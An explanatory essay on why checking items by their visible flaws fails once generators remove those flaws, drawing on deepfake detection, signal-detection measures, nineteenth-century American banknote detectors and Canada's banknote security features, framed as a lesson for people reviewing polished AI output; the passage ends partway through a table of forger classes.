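# When Flaws Stop Showing: What Forgery Teaches About Human Oversight of Polished AI Output

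## What does it mean to check something by its surface flaws?

Checking something by its surface flaws means looking for visible defects, such as a blurred line on a banknote, a misspelling in an email or a misshapen hand in a picture, and judging from them whether it is forged, machine-made or wrong. The method is quick and takes little training, and people use it on money, documents, medicines and AI output. It works only as long as the people or systems that produce such items leave visible defects in them.

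Fake videos show how short that time can be. A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced or invented a person's face. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) reported that the people in deepfakes hardly blink. The researchers collected 49 videos of real people, mostly interviews and presentations, and made a fake version of each with the software then available. Their program counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the real videos and 3.4 in the fakes. The fakes blinked so little because the software had learned faces from photographs, few of which show closed eyes. The researchers estimated that only about 7.5% of photographs would catch a person mid-blink, and the share online is lower still because people seldom post pictures of themselves with their eyes shut.

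According to a news report quoted in *Detecting Fake Videos* (Schneier, 2018), a few weeks after the draft paper went online, the team received anonymous emails with links to fakes whose subjects opened and closed their eyes more normally. Training on video frames, which include people mid-blink, is enough to supply the missing closed eyes. In a later article for The Conversation, *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them*, Lyu wrote that the newest deepfakes had adapted, and he moved on to other defects, such as a nose that points in a slightly different direction from the head. By January 2026 he had changed his advice. In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, Lyu (2026) wrote that the flicker and warping around the eyes and jawline had gone too, and that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate."

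The missing blink was a surface flaw, a visible defect that someone takes as a sign of something wrong. The generator is whoever or whatever makes the item being checked, such as an AI model, a photocopier or a forger with a printing press. The checker is the person or machine that accepts or rejects the item, and is usually called a reviewer when the item is AI work.

### Why flaws work at all

A lack of blinking in a video matters to a checker only because it tends to come with something the checker cares about and cannot see.

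When a human forger makes a product, its visible and hidden flaws usually share a cause, which is a lack of care or skill. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Substandard and falsified medical products*, advises people to examine the packaging of a medicine for its condition and for spelling or grammatical errors. A spelling mistake does not weaken a tablet, but a workshop that cannot get its labels right probably does not control its doses either. The WHO adds that some falsified medicines look almost identical to the real product, as one would expect if a workshop took care only with the packaging.

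The blink differed slightly because it came from the method and had little to do with carelessness. In either case, the checker relies on a correlation between the visible flaw and the underlying problem, and the generator can break it by repairing only the visible flaw. That is usually easier than fixing the underlying problem. For a forger of medicines, for example, a proofreader costs much less than a proper production line.

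Sometimes a flaw disappears by accident. The report that Schneier quotes mentioned a pulse as another thing that fakes might lack, and researchers later built detectors that read the heartbeat from tiny changes in skin colour. *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask* (Dijkstra, 2025) describes a new detector built by Peter Eisert of the Humboldt University of Berlin and his colleagues. On real people, it came within two or three beats a minute of an electrocardiogram. It also found a realistic pulse in recent deepfakes, which nobody had added on purpose. The pulse had carried over from the genuine video that supplied the facial movements. Eisert proposes looking at how blood flow varies across the face, which the deepfakes of 2025 still got wrong, but that flaw could also be removed.

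Bad spelling is the most familiar surface flaw in writing. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warned that AI tools can correct the human errors that might otherwise have alerted a victim. Public advice still relies partly on surface flaws. The same notice tells people to look for distorted hands and unrealistic teeth, and a later FBI notice also lists distorted hands but acknowledges that AI content is "often difficult to identify". The checklist in *How to spot a phishing email*, from the British government's Stop! Think Fraud, still includes spelling and grammar mistakes but notes that such emails are getting more sophisticated.

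These items are arguably worth keeping on the lists. A badly distorted hand is still good evidence of a fake, because real photographs hardly ever contain one. But a picture may still be fake even if the hands look fine.

### The link in numbers

Suppose a checker inspects 1,000 items, of which 100 are bad. A surface flaw shows in 80% of the bad items and in 10% of the good ones, since honest people misspell words too. The checker rejects every item with a flaw and accepts the other 830, of which 20, or 2.4%, are bad. Without the inspection, 10% of the accepted items would have been bad, so checking for flaws cuts the risk by about three quarters.

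If the generator then improves until flaws show in only 15% of the bad items, and nothing else changes, 895 items look clean and 85 of them (9.5%) are bad. The checker does the same work and rejects the same 90 good items, but the accepted pile is hardly better than the original one, in which 10% of the items were bad.

| | Flaws show in 80% of bad items | Flaws show in 15% of bad items |
|---|---|---|
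| Bad items rejected | 80 | 15 |
| Good items rejected | 90 | 90 |
| Clean-looking items | 830 | 895 |
| Bad items among the clean-looking | 20 (2.4%) | 85 (9.5%) |
| Bad share of the rejected items | 47% | 14% |
| Sensitivity (d-prime) | 2.12 | 0.25 |

After the change, total rejections fall from 170 to 105. A supervisor with no independent way of finding out which items were bad could easily mistake that for a drop in fraud.

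Several measures describe a checker's performance. The catch rate is the share of bad items that the checker rejects, 80% at first and 15% later; psychologists call it the hit rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that the checker wrongly rejects, 10% throughout. Prevalence is the share of bad items among all those inspected, also 10% here. Writing H for the catch rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for prevalence, the bad share of the accepted items is

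p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

When H equals F, this comes out at exactly p, and the inspection has achieved nothing.

A catch rate alone is a poor measure of a checker's skill, since a checker who rejects everything scores 100%. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) applies this point to people who watch for rare events over long periods. Their catch rate may fall because they have become worse at telling those events from ordinary ones, or only because they now want more evidence before raising the alarm. Counting false alarms helps to separate these explanations, because watchers who only want more evidence will also raise fewer false alarms.

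The standard measure of the ability itself is called d-prime. Imagine that each item arouses some amount of suspicion in the checker. Good items scatter around one average and bad items around a higher one, and d-prime is the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations. At zero the checker cannot tell good from bad at all. The formula, as given in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, is z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For the first checker that is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. After the generator improves, the same sum gives about 0.25. (The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, which real inspections will fit only roughly.)

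D-prime also shows how much a stricter checker could achieve. At a d-prime of 2.12, a checker who accepts a 20% false alarm rate could catch 90% of the bad items. Once the flaws have gone and d-prime is 0.25, getting back to an 80% catch rate would mean rejecting about 650 of the 900 good items, so telling people to be more suspicious doesn't help much.

A surface sign can become misleading as well as uninformative. Editors have long taken accomplished prose as a rough sign of careful research, and Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether it still is. They gathered 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review, dating from 2018 to mid-2024, and estimated from the wording of the abstracts which authors had used a language model. Among papers without signs of AI help, more complex writing went with a better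 chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted papers, it went with a worse chance, so an editor who chose the ones with more complex prose would, on average, have kept the weaker papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

It is unclear how far this generalises. Complex writing is related to flawless writing but not the same thing, and publication is a crude measure of quality. The detection method misses authors who heavily rewrote the model's text. The data also stop in June 2024, several generations of models ago, so the reversal may not have lasted. It seems safer to conclude that the old signal has been lost, since good prose has become so easy to produce.

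### Authenticity and correctness

"Bad" has so far covered two different faults. A deepfake lacks authenticity, which means coming from its claimed source, because it is not the recording it appears to be. A weak paper may well be the work of the people named on it, but its content is flawed. That is a problem of correctness, which is whether the content is true, sound or working, whoever made it.

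Medicine regulators distinguish falsified products from substandard ones. The WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* defines a falsified product as one that deliberately or fraudulently misrepresents its identity, composition or source, and a substandard product as an authorised one that fails its quality standards or specifications. A substandard medicine comes in a genuine box, so reading the label won't reveal that the tablets are defective. In principle, a well-made tablet could also come in a box that deliberately misstates the manufacturer.

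Money is an unusually simple case, because someone checking a banknote only needs to know whether it is genuine. A person overseeing AI usually knows where the output came from and needs to know whether it is right. For example, an engineer who has asked a model to fix a program wants to know whether the fix works. Sometimes the engineer also needs to confirm that the code is the same code that passed the tests, and not a version someone substituted afterwards.

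Proving where something came from does not prove that it is right. C2PA, an industry coalition that publishes a standard for signed records of how a file came about, says in its explainer that such information alone cannot establish that content is "true, accurate or factual". A signature can still help, but only by connecting a report to its publisher. If the publisher has a good track record, that gives readers some reason to believe the report.

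### What a checker can use in place of flaws

One alternative is to build a security feature into genuine items that is easy to check and hard to imitate, as banknotes do. The checker then looks for that feature instead of looking for mistakes. Farid, in *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI*, describes a simple digital version in which software adjusts every tenth pixel of an image so that its colour value is an even number. The change is invisible to the eye but detectable by a program, and the pattern is unlikely to arise by chance. Resizing the image destroys the pattern, so practical schemes have to be more robust.

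A missing feature counts against an item only if all genuine items have that feature. A central bank can more or less ensure this for its own notes, but nobody can ensure it for photographs. *Challenges in Digital Content Authentication and the Persistent Battle Against Fakes*, on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, gives the example of photographers who still love their antique Leica cameras. Those cameras don't digitally sign their pictures, so a genuine photograph can lack a signature.

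Another alternative is provenance, the record of where an item came from and who has handled it. Farid suggests computing a short fingerprint from a picture when it is created and storing the fingerprint in a secure register, so that anyone can compare a later copy with the original entry. The FBI's 2024 notice, which also advises checking hands and teeth, includes a low-technology equivalent. It tells people to hang up, look up the bank's number and call it themselves, which works however convincing the voice was. The EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, wants newsrooms to have both tools for spotting manipulation and signed material from trusted sources, which seems sensible while so much genuine footage carries no record.

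Security features and provenance are evidence of authenticity, and Farid notes that his methods do not test whether the content is true. To check correctness, the checker has to test the content itself. A laboratory can measure how much of the drug a tablet contains, whatever is on the box. A reviewer can run the program, redo the calculation or look up the source that a report cites. Good spelling doesn't help a bad item pass such a test, but a laboratory assay takes far longer than a glance at the label and usually uses up the tablet.

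## What happened when shopkeepers relied on printed lists of flaws in forged banknotes?

American shopkeepers in the first half of the nineteenth century checked banknotes against printed lists of known forgeries. They could catch a forgery this way once somebody had described it, but forgers kept making new ones, and most bad notes had few flaws in their engraving.

At that time the federal government left paper money to private banks, which issued notes in their own designs as promises to pay the holder in gold or silver. According to historian Stephen Mihm's *Accept No Imitations*, published in Commonplace, about 250 corporations issued notes in 1815, and 1,562 banks did by 1860. More than 10,000 kinds of note circulated by the late 1850s, so a Boston grocer could hardly know what a two-dollar note from Georgia should look like.

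The Boston printers Gilbert and Dean sold what was probably the first list in the winter of 1805–06. The single sheet listed nearly fifty forgeries and sold for 12½ cents, according to the American Numismatic Society's *Gilbert & Dean and Counterfeiting in Boston, 1806-1808*. A pamphlet followed in June. Dillistin's *Bank note reporters and counterfeit detectors* reprints one entry, about a ten-dollar note from Wiscasset, Maine, with a picture of a shipyard. The forgery had "a workshop without windows" and paper that was "whiter and more spungy", while real notes showed the windows plainly.

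Periodicals called bank note reporters or counterfeit detectors began to appear in New York in about 1826. They listed the discount at which brokers would buy each bank's notes, followed by brief descriptions of the fakes, such as "5s, spurious—whaling scene in an arch". The best known, John Thompson's, had a claimed circulation of 100,000 by 1855.

People who checked a detector were sometimes still unsure whether to accept a note. When the geologist Charles Lyell offered some dollar notes as a deposit at a Philadelphia lending library in 1842, the woman at the counter looked them up in her detector and still hesitated. She accepted them only after he promised to take the same notes back later and pay her in cash.

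### Four kinds of bad note

Dillistin distinguishes four main kinds of bad note, which gave themselves away in different places.

| Kind | How the forger made it | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | Copied a bank's real note | Rough or uneven engraving |
| Spurious | Put a bank's name on a design it had never used | The bank's real design |
| Altered | Replaced a failed bank's name on a real note with a sound bank's name | Thin paper or damaged printing around the name |
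| Raised | Changed a real note to a higher value | Crowded letters or pasted-on figures |

In 1859 the New York bankers Gwynne and Day wrote that nearly 4,000 kinds of fraudulent note were in circulation. Only a little over 200 were engraved imitations of real notes, and few of those were good. They had a reason to play down the imitations, because they were selling a book of descriptions of genuine notes, which would expose almost any bad note except a close copy. But in 1853 an anonymous New York bank teller had already described forgers moving from copying notes to altering them, which took only a few chemicals, some glue and a pair of scissors, and spared them the expense of engraving.

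Altered notes were hard to catch because most of the note was real. When a bank failed, forgers could buy its notes for almost nothing. They removed the failed bank's name and town, then printed or pasted in those of a sound bank. The same professional engravers who supplied sound banks had engraved the rest. A shopkeeper could therefore tell from the fine engraving that a professional had made the plate, but not which bank owed the money.

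Some altered notes did look odd. One labeled as coming from Cherry Valley, New York, showed soldiers behind cotton bales at the Battle of New Orleans, because it was originally a Tennessee note. Detectors also included advice to hold a suspect note up to the light, since removing the old name often thinned the paper. Forgers who got hold of a failed bank's printing plate could avoid that flaw too. They hammered the old place name out of the metal, engraved a new one and printed notes on undamaged paper.

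### Where the lists fell short

The lists did some good. Even Laban Heath, who sold a rival method, accepted in *Heath's Greatly Improved and Enlarged Infallible Government Counterfeit Detector, at Sight* that a forgery of a local bank's note could no longer be passed once people knew about it. Nobody can say how much money this saved, because nobody knew how much counterfeit money there was. Commonplace reports contemporary guesses that between a tenth and a half of all paper money was counterfeit, while Invention & Technology's *Illegal Tender* cites a newspaper claim of 80% in 1862.

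The most obvious weakness of the lists was that they went out of date. Gilbert and Dean had to add a postscript to their pamphlet after a month, blaming a new gang who were "better workmen than their predecessors". A Philadelphia detector of 1841 carried a warning on its cover that an out-of-date copy would "only calculate to deceive" its reader. By Gwynne and Day's account, at least ten new spurious notes appeared each week in the late 1850s. At that rate, a shopkeeper with a monthly detector would be about forty fakes behind by the end of the month, even if the publisher heard of each one immediately. Fresher news cost more. In 1848 Thompson charged 50 cents a year for his monthly edition and $12 for the daily one.

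Forgers also exploited the delay. In *The Universal Counterfeit and Altered Bank Note Detector, at Sight*, Foote complained in 1853 that they released each new forgery in several places at once, so the lists helped "too often after the mischief is done". Heath made the complaint in similar words in 1864, adding that many men threw away their printed lists after accepting half a dozen bad notes. Both men were advertising an alternative, but the list publishers' own warnings suggest they were right about the delay.

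As the lists came to cover more forgeries, they became harder to use. A St Louis detector described 159 fakes in 1831, and another detector listed 1,395 bad notes in 1839. An estimate from 1862 put the number of different fakes at 5,902. One writer joked in 1855 that the detector would soon rival Webster's Dictionary in size, and said that most people took notes without looking at them.

Merchants who did examine a note often relied on signs that other people had already accepted it. The historian William Graham Sumner, whom Dillistin quotes, described a merchant studying a note for two or three minutes and trusting it more if it was dirty and full of pinholes. Banks filed notes on pins, so the holes suggested that a bank had handled the note and found it good. Heath pointed out that forgers could easily add both dirt and holes.

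A genuine note was also worthless if the bank behind it had no money, and the publishers of detectors could be bribed to support such notes. After the Litchfield Bank in Connecticut stopped payment in 1858, investigators heard that it had paid several New York detectors to support its notes. In 1857 a New York stockbroker accepted $100 in genuine notes of the Bentonville Bank, Illinois, because a detector published the day before had quoted them at a discount of only 1%. The bank turned out to have occupied the back of a grocery store, and its notes were worth at most a few cents on the dollar.

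### Did forgers use the lists?

The Historic New Orleans Collection's *A Nation of Counterfeiters* states that the detectors helped forgers more often than they helped merchants, because forgers used the illustrations and sample signatures to improve their work. It names no forger who did so, though it would make sense for a forger to read a list of his own mistakes and correct them.

The evidence from the period is also thin. An 1843 letter to the New York Herald accused the lists of helping forgers, but the reason it gave was that dealers trusted the lists and stopped looking carefully. John S. Dye, who published a detector himself, said in an 1856 lecture that describing fakes had been a forger's idea and had benefited forgers ever since, but the report of the lecture gives no example. The forger Stephen Burroughs published a mocking letter that he claimed to have sent to Gilbert and Dean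 in 1809. If the letter is genuine, he had read their pamphlet, but he may not have learned anything from it.

The case that publications helped forgers is stronger for material that showed what genuine notes looked like. In 1849 Thompson began giving subscribers a booklet of bank officers' signatures, which eventually contained more than 1,500. Dillistin was surprised that anyone had published it and assumed that forgers found it invaluable. The US Treasury evidently saw a similar danger. When Heath asked to print pieces of the government's engraving in his manual, officials agreed only if he used mutilated dies (dies were the small engraved blocks from which printers built up a plate). The risk was real and people at the time took it seriously, but how often forgers used a list to correct their work remains unknown.

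### Describing the genuine notes instead

Dye responded to the delay by describing the real notes. His *Bank Note Plate Delineator* of 1855 covered about 1,200 banks in 288 pages. He wrote that ordinary detectors could only "cry thief after the goods have been stolen". Two years later, a competitor published a nearly identical book that repeated Dye's misprint "Central Bakk".

Thompson's version recorded, for example, that the genuine one-dollar note of the Cataract City Bank in Paterson, New Jersey, showed hogs and fowls. If a customer offered a Cataract City dollar with a ship on it, the shopkeeper could refuse it even if nobody had reported that forgery. A shopkeeper with only a list of fakes would accept any note that wasn't on it. Checking against a register of genuine notes caught most spurious notes, and many altered and raised ones, on the day they appeared.

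The register had to be complete, however, or shopkeepers would refuse honest customers' money whenever a bank changed its design. Thompson's had reached its thirty-first edition by 1867. The register also didn't help against a good copy, which would show the hogs and fowls in the correct positions.

Altered and raised notes could also escape detection, because engravers used the same stock pictures for different banks and values. The anonymous teller of 1853 suggested a rule that anyone could remember: the main picture would have one prominent object on a one-dollar note, two on a two, three on a three and five on a five. A raised note would then show its original value at a glance. He admitted that nobody had tried this.

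### Steel plates and lessons in engraving

Jacob Perkins, an inventor from Massachusetts, wanted to make genuine notes too hard to copy. Printers had been using copper plates, which began to wear after about 5,000 impressions. When an engraver touched up a worn plate or cut a new one, the result never quite matched the original, so two genuine notes could differ slightly.

Invention & Technology describes a method for using steel that Perkins had mostly worked out by 1804. He softened a steel plate, engraved it and hardened it again. Then he rolled a soft steel cylinder over it under great pressure, so the cylinder picked up the design in relief. Once hardened, the cylinder could press the same design into any number of new plates, each good for up to 30,000 impressions. Engravers later added patterns from the geometric lathe, a machine that cut interlaced curves too regular to cut by hand.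 In 1809 Massachusetts required its banks to use steel engraving.

Perkins boasted that nobody could imitate his notes, but forgers did. His method also made it easy to duplicate genuine pieces of engraving, and some dies sold at auction in New York in 1841 ended up with forgers. Dye told his audience in 1856 that the quality of genuine notes had driven forgers towards spurious and altered ones. This is an example of displacement, in which fraud moves from a strengthened point to a weaker one. The plates also did not protect against dishonest banks. The Farmers' Exchange Bank in Rhode Island adopted Perkins's design and then, in 1808, issued far more notes than it could redeem.

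Fine machine engraving was of little use to people who did not know what to look for, so Foote and Heath tried to teach them. Their principle was that machines did most of the engraving on genuine notes, while forgers had to work by hand. Foote estimated that the machinery cost $50,000 to $100,000, a lot for a forger to risk on equipment that the police might seize.

Foote arranged his method in seven rules, starting with the lathe work. On a genuine note, the fine white lines run unbroken through the whole pattern. On a forgery, a magnifying glass shows irregular black dots, which he compared to cobblestones. A second test was to compare two ornaments on the same note that were meant to be alike. They should match exactly because both came from one die, and a forger cutting each by hand could not make them identical. Heath also printed parts of the genuine engraving in his book, so readers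 could hold them beside a suspect note.

This improved on the lists because readers learned one skill that applied to every bank and to forgeries nobody had yet described. It was less useful on an altered note, where the lathe work was genuine and only the shading of a few inserted letters might be wrong. It also took time and good light. Heath sold a combined microscope and spyglass for $8 because the magnifiers banks used had failed to reveal some recent forgeries. The books contain plenty of praise from bankers, but that doesn't show how many forgeries readers caught.

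### Colour against the camera

Photography threatened the principle behind these lessons, because a camera could copy machine-made lines without engraving. In 1856 a banking magazine worried that photographic copies would fool all but the best judges.

Early photographs were black and white, so banks began to print large letters and figures in colour. Thompson's register marked the coloured notes with a special sign and assured readers that the colour "effectually guards against photographic counterfeits". This worked only for a while. *Security is in the bank note* (Iddon, 2023) explains that forgers removed the coloured ink from a real note, photographed the black part and added the colour by another process. Printers responded with a green ink that was almost impossible to remove, which gave the federal "greenback" its name. The green ink slowed copying but did not end it, since forgers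 also learned to separate colours with masks and filters.

### One currency

Abel Brewster, a Philadelphia engraver, suggested in 1810 that all American banknotes should share much of their design. That began to happen only during the Civil War, when the federal government printed its own notes to pay for the war and, from 1863, chartered national banks whose notes followed common designs. A 10% federal tax drove the old state banks' notes out of use in 1866. One leading guide to counterfeits had already given up its weekly edition that January, explaining that counterfeiters had much less to do and that a weekly detector was much less needed.

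Spurious and altered notes had depended on people not knowing what genuine notes looked like. After the change, so few designs were in use that people could learn them all and notice an invented one. The change did not stop good copies, and Heath argued that it made them more profitable. A forged greenback could pass anywhere in the country, so a forger whose notes became known in one state could take them to another. A forger of national bank notes could change the bank's name on his plate each time people caught on, with about 1,600 banks to choose from.

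Good forgeries soon appeared. Heath wrote that fake greenbacks had passed over the counters of leading banks, and that a forged $50 note had deceived some of the most experienced judges. Somebody made a version of the forged $50 more convincing by pasting on a portrait of Alexander Hamilton cut from a real $2 note. Heath called the fake 50-cent note the best-executed counterfeit ever issued.

Yet he also insisted that the lathe work on forged 50-cent notes showed immediately that they were fake, and that hundreds passed because nobody checked it. He had a book to sell, but Invention & Technology also reports that people examined the new notes less carefully than the old ones because the government now backed them.

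The government also founded the Secret Service in July 1865 to pursue the forgers. It infiltrated gangs and traced sales of printing supplies. Counterfeiting had greatly declined by the end of the century, although it is hard to say how much of that was due to policing and how much to having fewer banknote designs.

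## What did central banks do once anyone could copy a banknote?

Central banks stopped relying on the printed picture and added features that scanners and printers cannot reproduce, such as foil that changes colour when tilted. These features defeated most amateurs, but better-equipped forgers learned to imitate them one by one, so the banks have had to keep issuing new designs.

### Forgery without a printing press

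For most of the twentieth century, a forger needed a press, someone who could run it and a network of people to spend the notes. Colour photocopiers weakened that barrier in the 1980s, and cheap scanners and inkjet printers largely removed it in the 1990s.

The best record of the change comes from the United States, where the Secret Service collects every counterfeit that the police or the public find. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, used its data on 8.5 million passed notes and 5.6 million seized notes from 1995 to 2004. A passed note is a fake that somebody accepted before anyone noticed, while a seized note is one the authorities confiscated before it circulated. Digital equipment produced 13.9% of the passed $20 fakes in 1995, 88% by 1998 and 98.5% by 2004. Among $100 fakes, the share rose only from 12% to 55%. This fits the paper's model, in which people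 examine larger notes more carefully, so forgers have to make better copies.

These percentages leave out fakes from Colombia, where large criminal printing operations were still running. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), written by a committee advising the US government on banknote design, gives lower figures of under 1% in 1995 and 54% in 2005. The 2005 figure appears to be a share of dollar value and to include seized notes, so professionally printed $100 fakes count for much more in it. By either measure, a method that was rare in 1995 was the most common one ten years later.

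The police also seized a much smaller share of counterfeit money before it circulated, down from about 90% between 1970 and 1985 to about 20% between 2000 and 2007. A forger with a press usually printed a large batch and stored it, so one raid could catch thousands of notes. The typical hobbyist had no such stockpile. The National Research Council describes him as about 18, printing a few $20 notes at a time at home or at work and spending them himself.

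The sums were still small. People around the world accepted about $61 million in fake dollars in 2005, less than 0.01% of the value in circulation. But central banks don't refund counterfeits, so whoever is holding the note when somebody spots it loses its full value.

### What a scanner misses

A scanner shines light on a flat note and records the colours that reflect back, and a printer puts those colours on another sheet. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) predicted that designers would eventually be unable to stop casual forgers from copying images this way, because cameras, software and printers would keep improving for reasons unrelated to banknotes. It advised designers to rely on properties that the process cannot capture.

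One such property is a colour that changes with the viewing angle. Canadian notes of the 1990s carried a foil patch that looked gold from one angle and green from another, because very thin layers in the foil reflect different colours in different directions. A scanner records the patch from only one angle, so the printer reproduces a single colour in ordinary ink. The copy may look right lying on a counter, but it stays the same colour when a cashier tilts it.

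Another is the way light passes through a note. A traditional watermark is a picture formed by thicker and thinner areas of the paper, and it appears when someone holds the note up to the light. A scanner records reflected light, so it misses most of this. Later Canadian notes added a number printed partly on the front and partly on the back. Against the light, the parts form a complete number only if the two sides line up almost perfectly, which is difficult for a forger who prints one side at a time. Plastic notes can have a transparent window, which a forger can't reproduce by printing on paper.

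Raised ink lets people check a banknote by touch. The US Bureau of Engraving and Printing covers an engraved plate with ink and wipes the surface clean, which leaves ink only in the grooves. A press then forces the paper into those grooves under an estimated 20 tons of pressure, and the ink forms ridges on the paper. An inkjet copy feels smooth because the droplets soak into the paper.

Forgers can imitate all of these, but only by adding a second process. Some press ridges into the paper without ink, and others imitate shiny or colour-changing parts with craft foil, nail polish or car touch-up paint. A poor imitation may be enough if nobody tests it. Amusement Network's *Bacta Issues Fraud Warning to Operators Following Circulation of Counterfeit £20 Notes* passes on police advice about a recent fake £20 note. When someone tilts a genuine note, the wording in its hologram changes between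 "Twenty" and "Pounds". On the fake the wording stays the same, so a cashier who only checked that there was a hologram would accept it.

### Canada's notes

Canada has tried most of these ideas. The Bank of Canada published *The Canadian Journey*, a history by its employees Moxley, Meubus and Brown. It explains that the bank used to replace its note designs about every 15 years because forgers improved as they got to know each one. The notes of 1954 lasted 13 years before anyone forged them heavily. By 1973, people were finding more than 950 fake $50 notes for every million genuine ones, and shopkeepers remained wary of the $50 for years afterwards.

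In the 1970s the Bank issued new notes with a range of tints beneath the main colour, which forgers' offset presses could not easily match. Quercioli and Smith calculate that the rate of passed counterfeits fell by 93% to 99% from its peak, depending on the denomination. Some forgers chose an easier target. According to *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007), a review by the RCMP, the national police, Canada became a centre for forging American notes, which were still printed mostly in one colour.

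Colour photocopiers threatened to undo this success. The Bank anticipated this and spent 16 years and millions of dollars developing the gold-and-green patch, which first appeared on the $50 note in December 1989 and later on the other notes worth $20 or more. The patch protected these notes for most of the 1990s.

The Bank then chose a bad time to save money. Counterfeiting was low, the government was cutting costs, and people were predicting the end of cash. The Bank planned to print its next notes on plastic layered between sheets of paper, but the manufacturer withdrew in December 1999. The new $10 note came out in January 2001 on ordinary cotton paper, with three shiny maple leaves improvised to replace the image planned for the plastic layer. The $5 followed a year later. Neither note had the colour-changing patch, and forgers soon targeted both.

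Meanwhile, someone had learned to copy the patch, and in 2001 shops between Windsor and Montreal began finding fake $100 notes with good paper, fluorescent marks and imitation foil. About 70,000 eventually entered circulation. About 15% of retailers in that region put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes, and shops elsewhere did the same. The National Research Council cites a Bank of Canada finding that as many as 11% of merchants had stopped taking the $100 when fakes reached 300 per million. At that rate only 0.03% of $100 notes were fake, so nearly all the notes these shops refused were genuine.

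Counterfeiting in Canada peaked in 2004 at 470 fakes per million notes, and at 1,292 per million for the weakly protected $10. That year the Bank of Canada issued new $20, $50 and $100 notes with a metallic stripe, a watermark, a see-through number and a colour-changing thread. It upgraded the $10 in 2005 and the $5 in 2006. The Bank's *Annual Report 2006* shows that the number of fakes found in circulation fell from 552,700 in 2004 to 287,088 in 2006. By July 2007 the rate had fallen to 133 per million.

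Professional forgers learned to copy the stripe too. In 2008 they passed more than 63,700 fake striped $100 notes, mostly in Toronto and Montreal, and 7% to 8% of the shops there put up refusal signs again.

In 2011 the Bank began switching to polymer, a plastic that allows transparent windows. The Maclean's article *Is that new polymer bill the real deal?* describes some of the first forgeries, seven $100 notes from British Columbia that shared one serial number and had no raised ink. Only 59 polymer fakes had turned up by then, compared with more than 500 million genuine notes issued. The police worried that people did not yet know the new features well enough to check them.

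In 2014 Canadians accepted 62,418 fakes of all kinds, or 36 per million notes. The Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025) gives a 2024 figure of 22,478. The 2024 fakes had a face value of $1.2 million, which works out at about $10 for every million dollars in circulation, compared with $37 in 2014.

### How much of this was the design?

The colour notes of the 1970s are the best evidence that a new design can reduce counterfeiting without much other help, because the Bank replaced one denomination at a time. It issued the colour $20 in June 1970, the $10 in November 1971, the $5 in December 1972, the $50 in May 1975 and the $100 in May 1976. Counterfeiting peaked in the year of the change for four of the five notes, and a year later for the $5. Better policing would probably have reduced forgery of all the notes at about the same time. The Bank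 may have timed some changes to follow a surge that would have subsided anyway, but a natural decline of 99% seems unlikely.

The fall after 2004 is harder to explain, since the Bank issued the striped notes, withdrew old ones, trained retailers and lobbied police and prosecutors all at once. Some signs still suggest that design mattered. Nearly three-quarters of the fakes found over those years copied older notes, even though those were quickly disappearing from circulation. The RCMP found that hobbyists kept copying the old designs, moved into card fraud or made poor copies of the striped notes.

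Policing mattered more against organised groups, because a few of them made many of the fakes. One investigation in British Columbia covered about a fifth of the value of all counterfeits found in Canada in 2004. In Winnipeg, the supply dried up after police arrested a ringleader in 2005. In 2006, police broke up a Toronto operation that had produced over $9 million in fakes, including copies of four of the striped notes. The RCMP credits special counterfeiting squads with part of the decline, but they were only set up in 2006, when counterfeiting had already been falling for a year.

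The effect of training is the least certain. The Bank's national campaign began in 2004, together with the new notes, and cashiers had to know about the colour-changing thread to check it, so the effects of the training and the notes are hard to separate. The National Research Council says that education in Canada "dramatically decreased" the acceptance of fakes, but it relies on a talk by a Bank of Canada official and gives no figures.

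Counterfeiting also fell partly because criminals moved to other kinds of fraud. Credit and debit card fraud grew to almost $400 million a year over the same period, and the RCMP believed that organised criminals had switched to it because it paid better and carried less risk.

### What it cost

A striped paper note cost 10 cents to make and its polymer replacement cost 23 cents. But polymer lasts about four times as long, so it costs less over time, at about 6 cents for each paper note it replaces. A $10 note issued in 2018 with additional security features costs 27 cents.

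The Bank spent almost $20 million developing its first polymer series. Banks, shops and the operators of vending and gambling machines spent an estimated $100 million adapting their equipment to the new notes. Fakes passed in 2004, the worst year, had a face value of only about $13 million, so the change would have taken many years to pay for itself through the direct losses it prevented. The stronger argument for it is that shops had twice started refusing genuine money when fakes were still very rare.

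### Features for different checkers

Firth and Balodis, describing how the Bank of Canada tests its designs, sort security features by how much training and time it takes to check them. Features meant for the public should require no training and almost no effort. Cashiers can learn a little more, and bank tellers more still. Features that take specialised training and a lot of time are for the police and their laboratories. The Bank tested several complete designs on members of the public and chose the polymer note partly because untrained people could easily tell it from a fake.

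Machines check different features from people, mostly magnetic ink, patterns visible in infrared light and the way the paper glows under ultraviolet, as the National Research Council explained in 2007. A cheap vending machine may test a single property, while a better reader takes ten or more measurements. A high-speed counter has 0.04 seconds to check each note. Most machines scan only a narrow strip, so they don't check the watermark and security thread that a person would look for. A forger who has perfected a note to fool cashiers may therefore have done nothing to get it past a machine.

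The central bank is the last of all these checks, and it sorts the notes that commercial banks return to it. According to the council, the Federal Reserve's machines catch every counterfeit that reaches them. This protects the currency better than it protects shopkeepers, because by then somebody has already lost money on the note or passed it on without noticing.

The tiers also reflect differences among forgers. The council's 2006 report divided them into five classes, listed here with the value of the fakes that people in the United States accepted in 2005. (The Secret Service data combine hobbyists with petty criminals.)

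| Class of forger | Usual method | Passed in the US, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Alters real notes by hand, for example by pasting on new numbers | Too little to register |
| Hobbyist | Home or office printer and craft supplies | $31.3 million, with petty criminals |
| Petty criminal | The same equipment, plus special inks and paper | See above |
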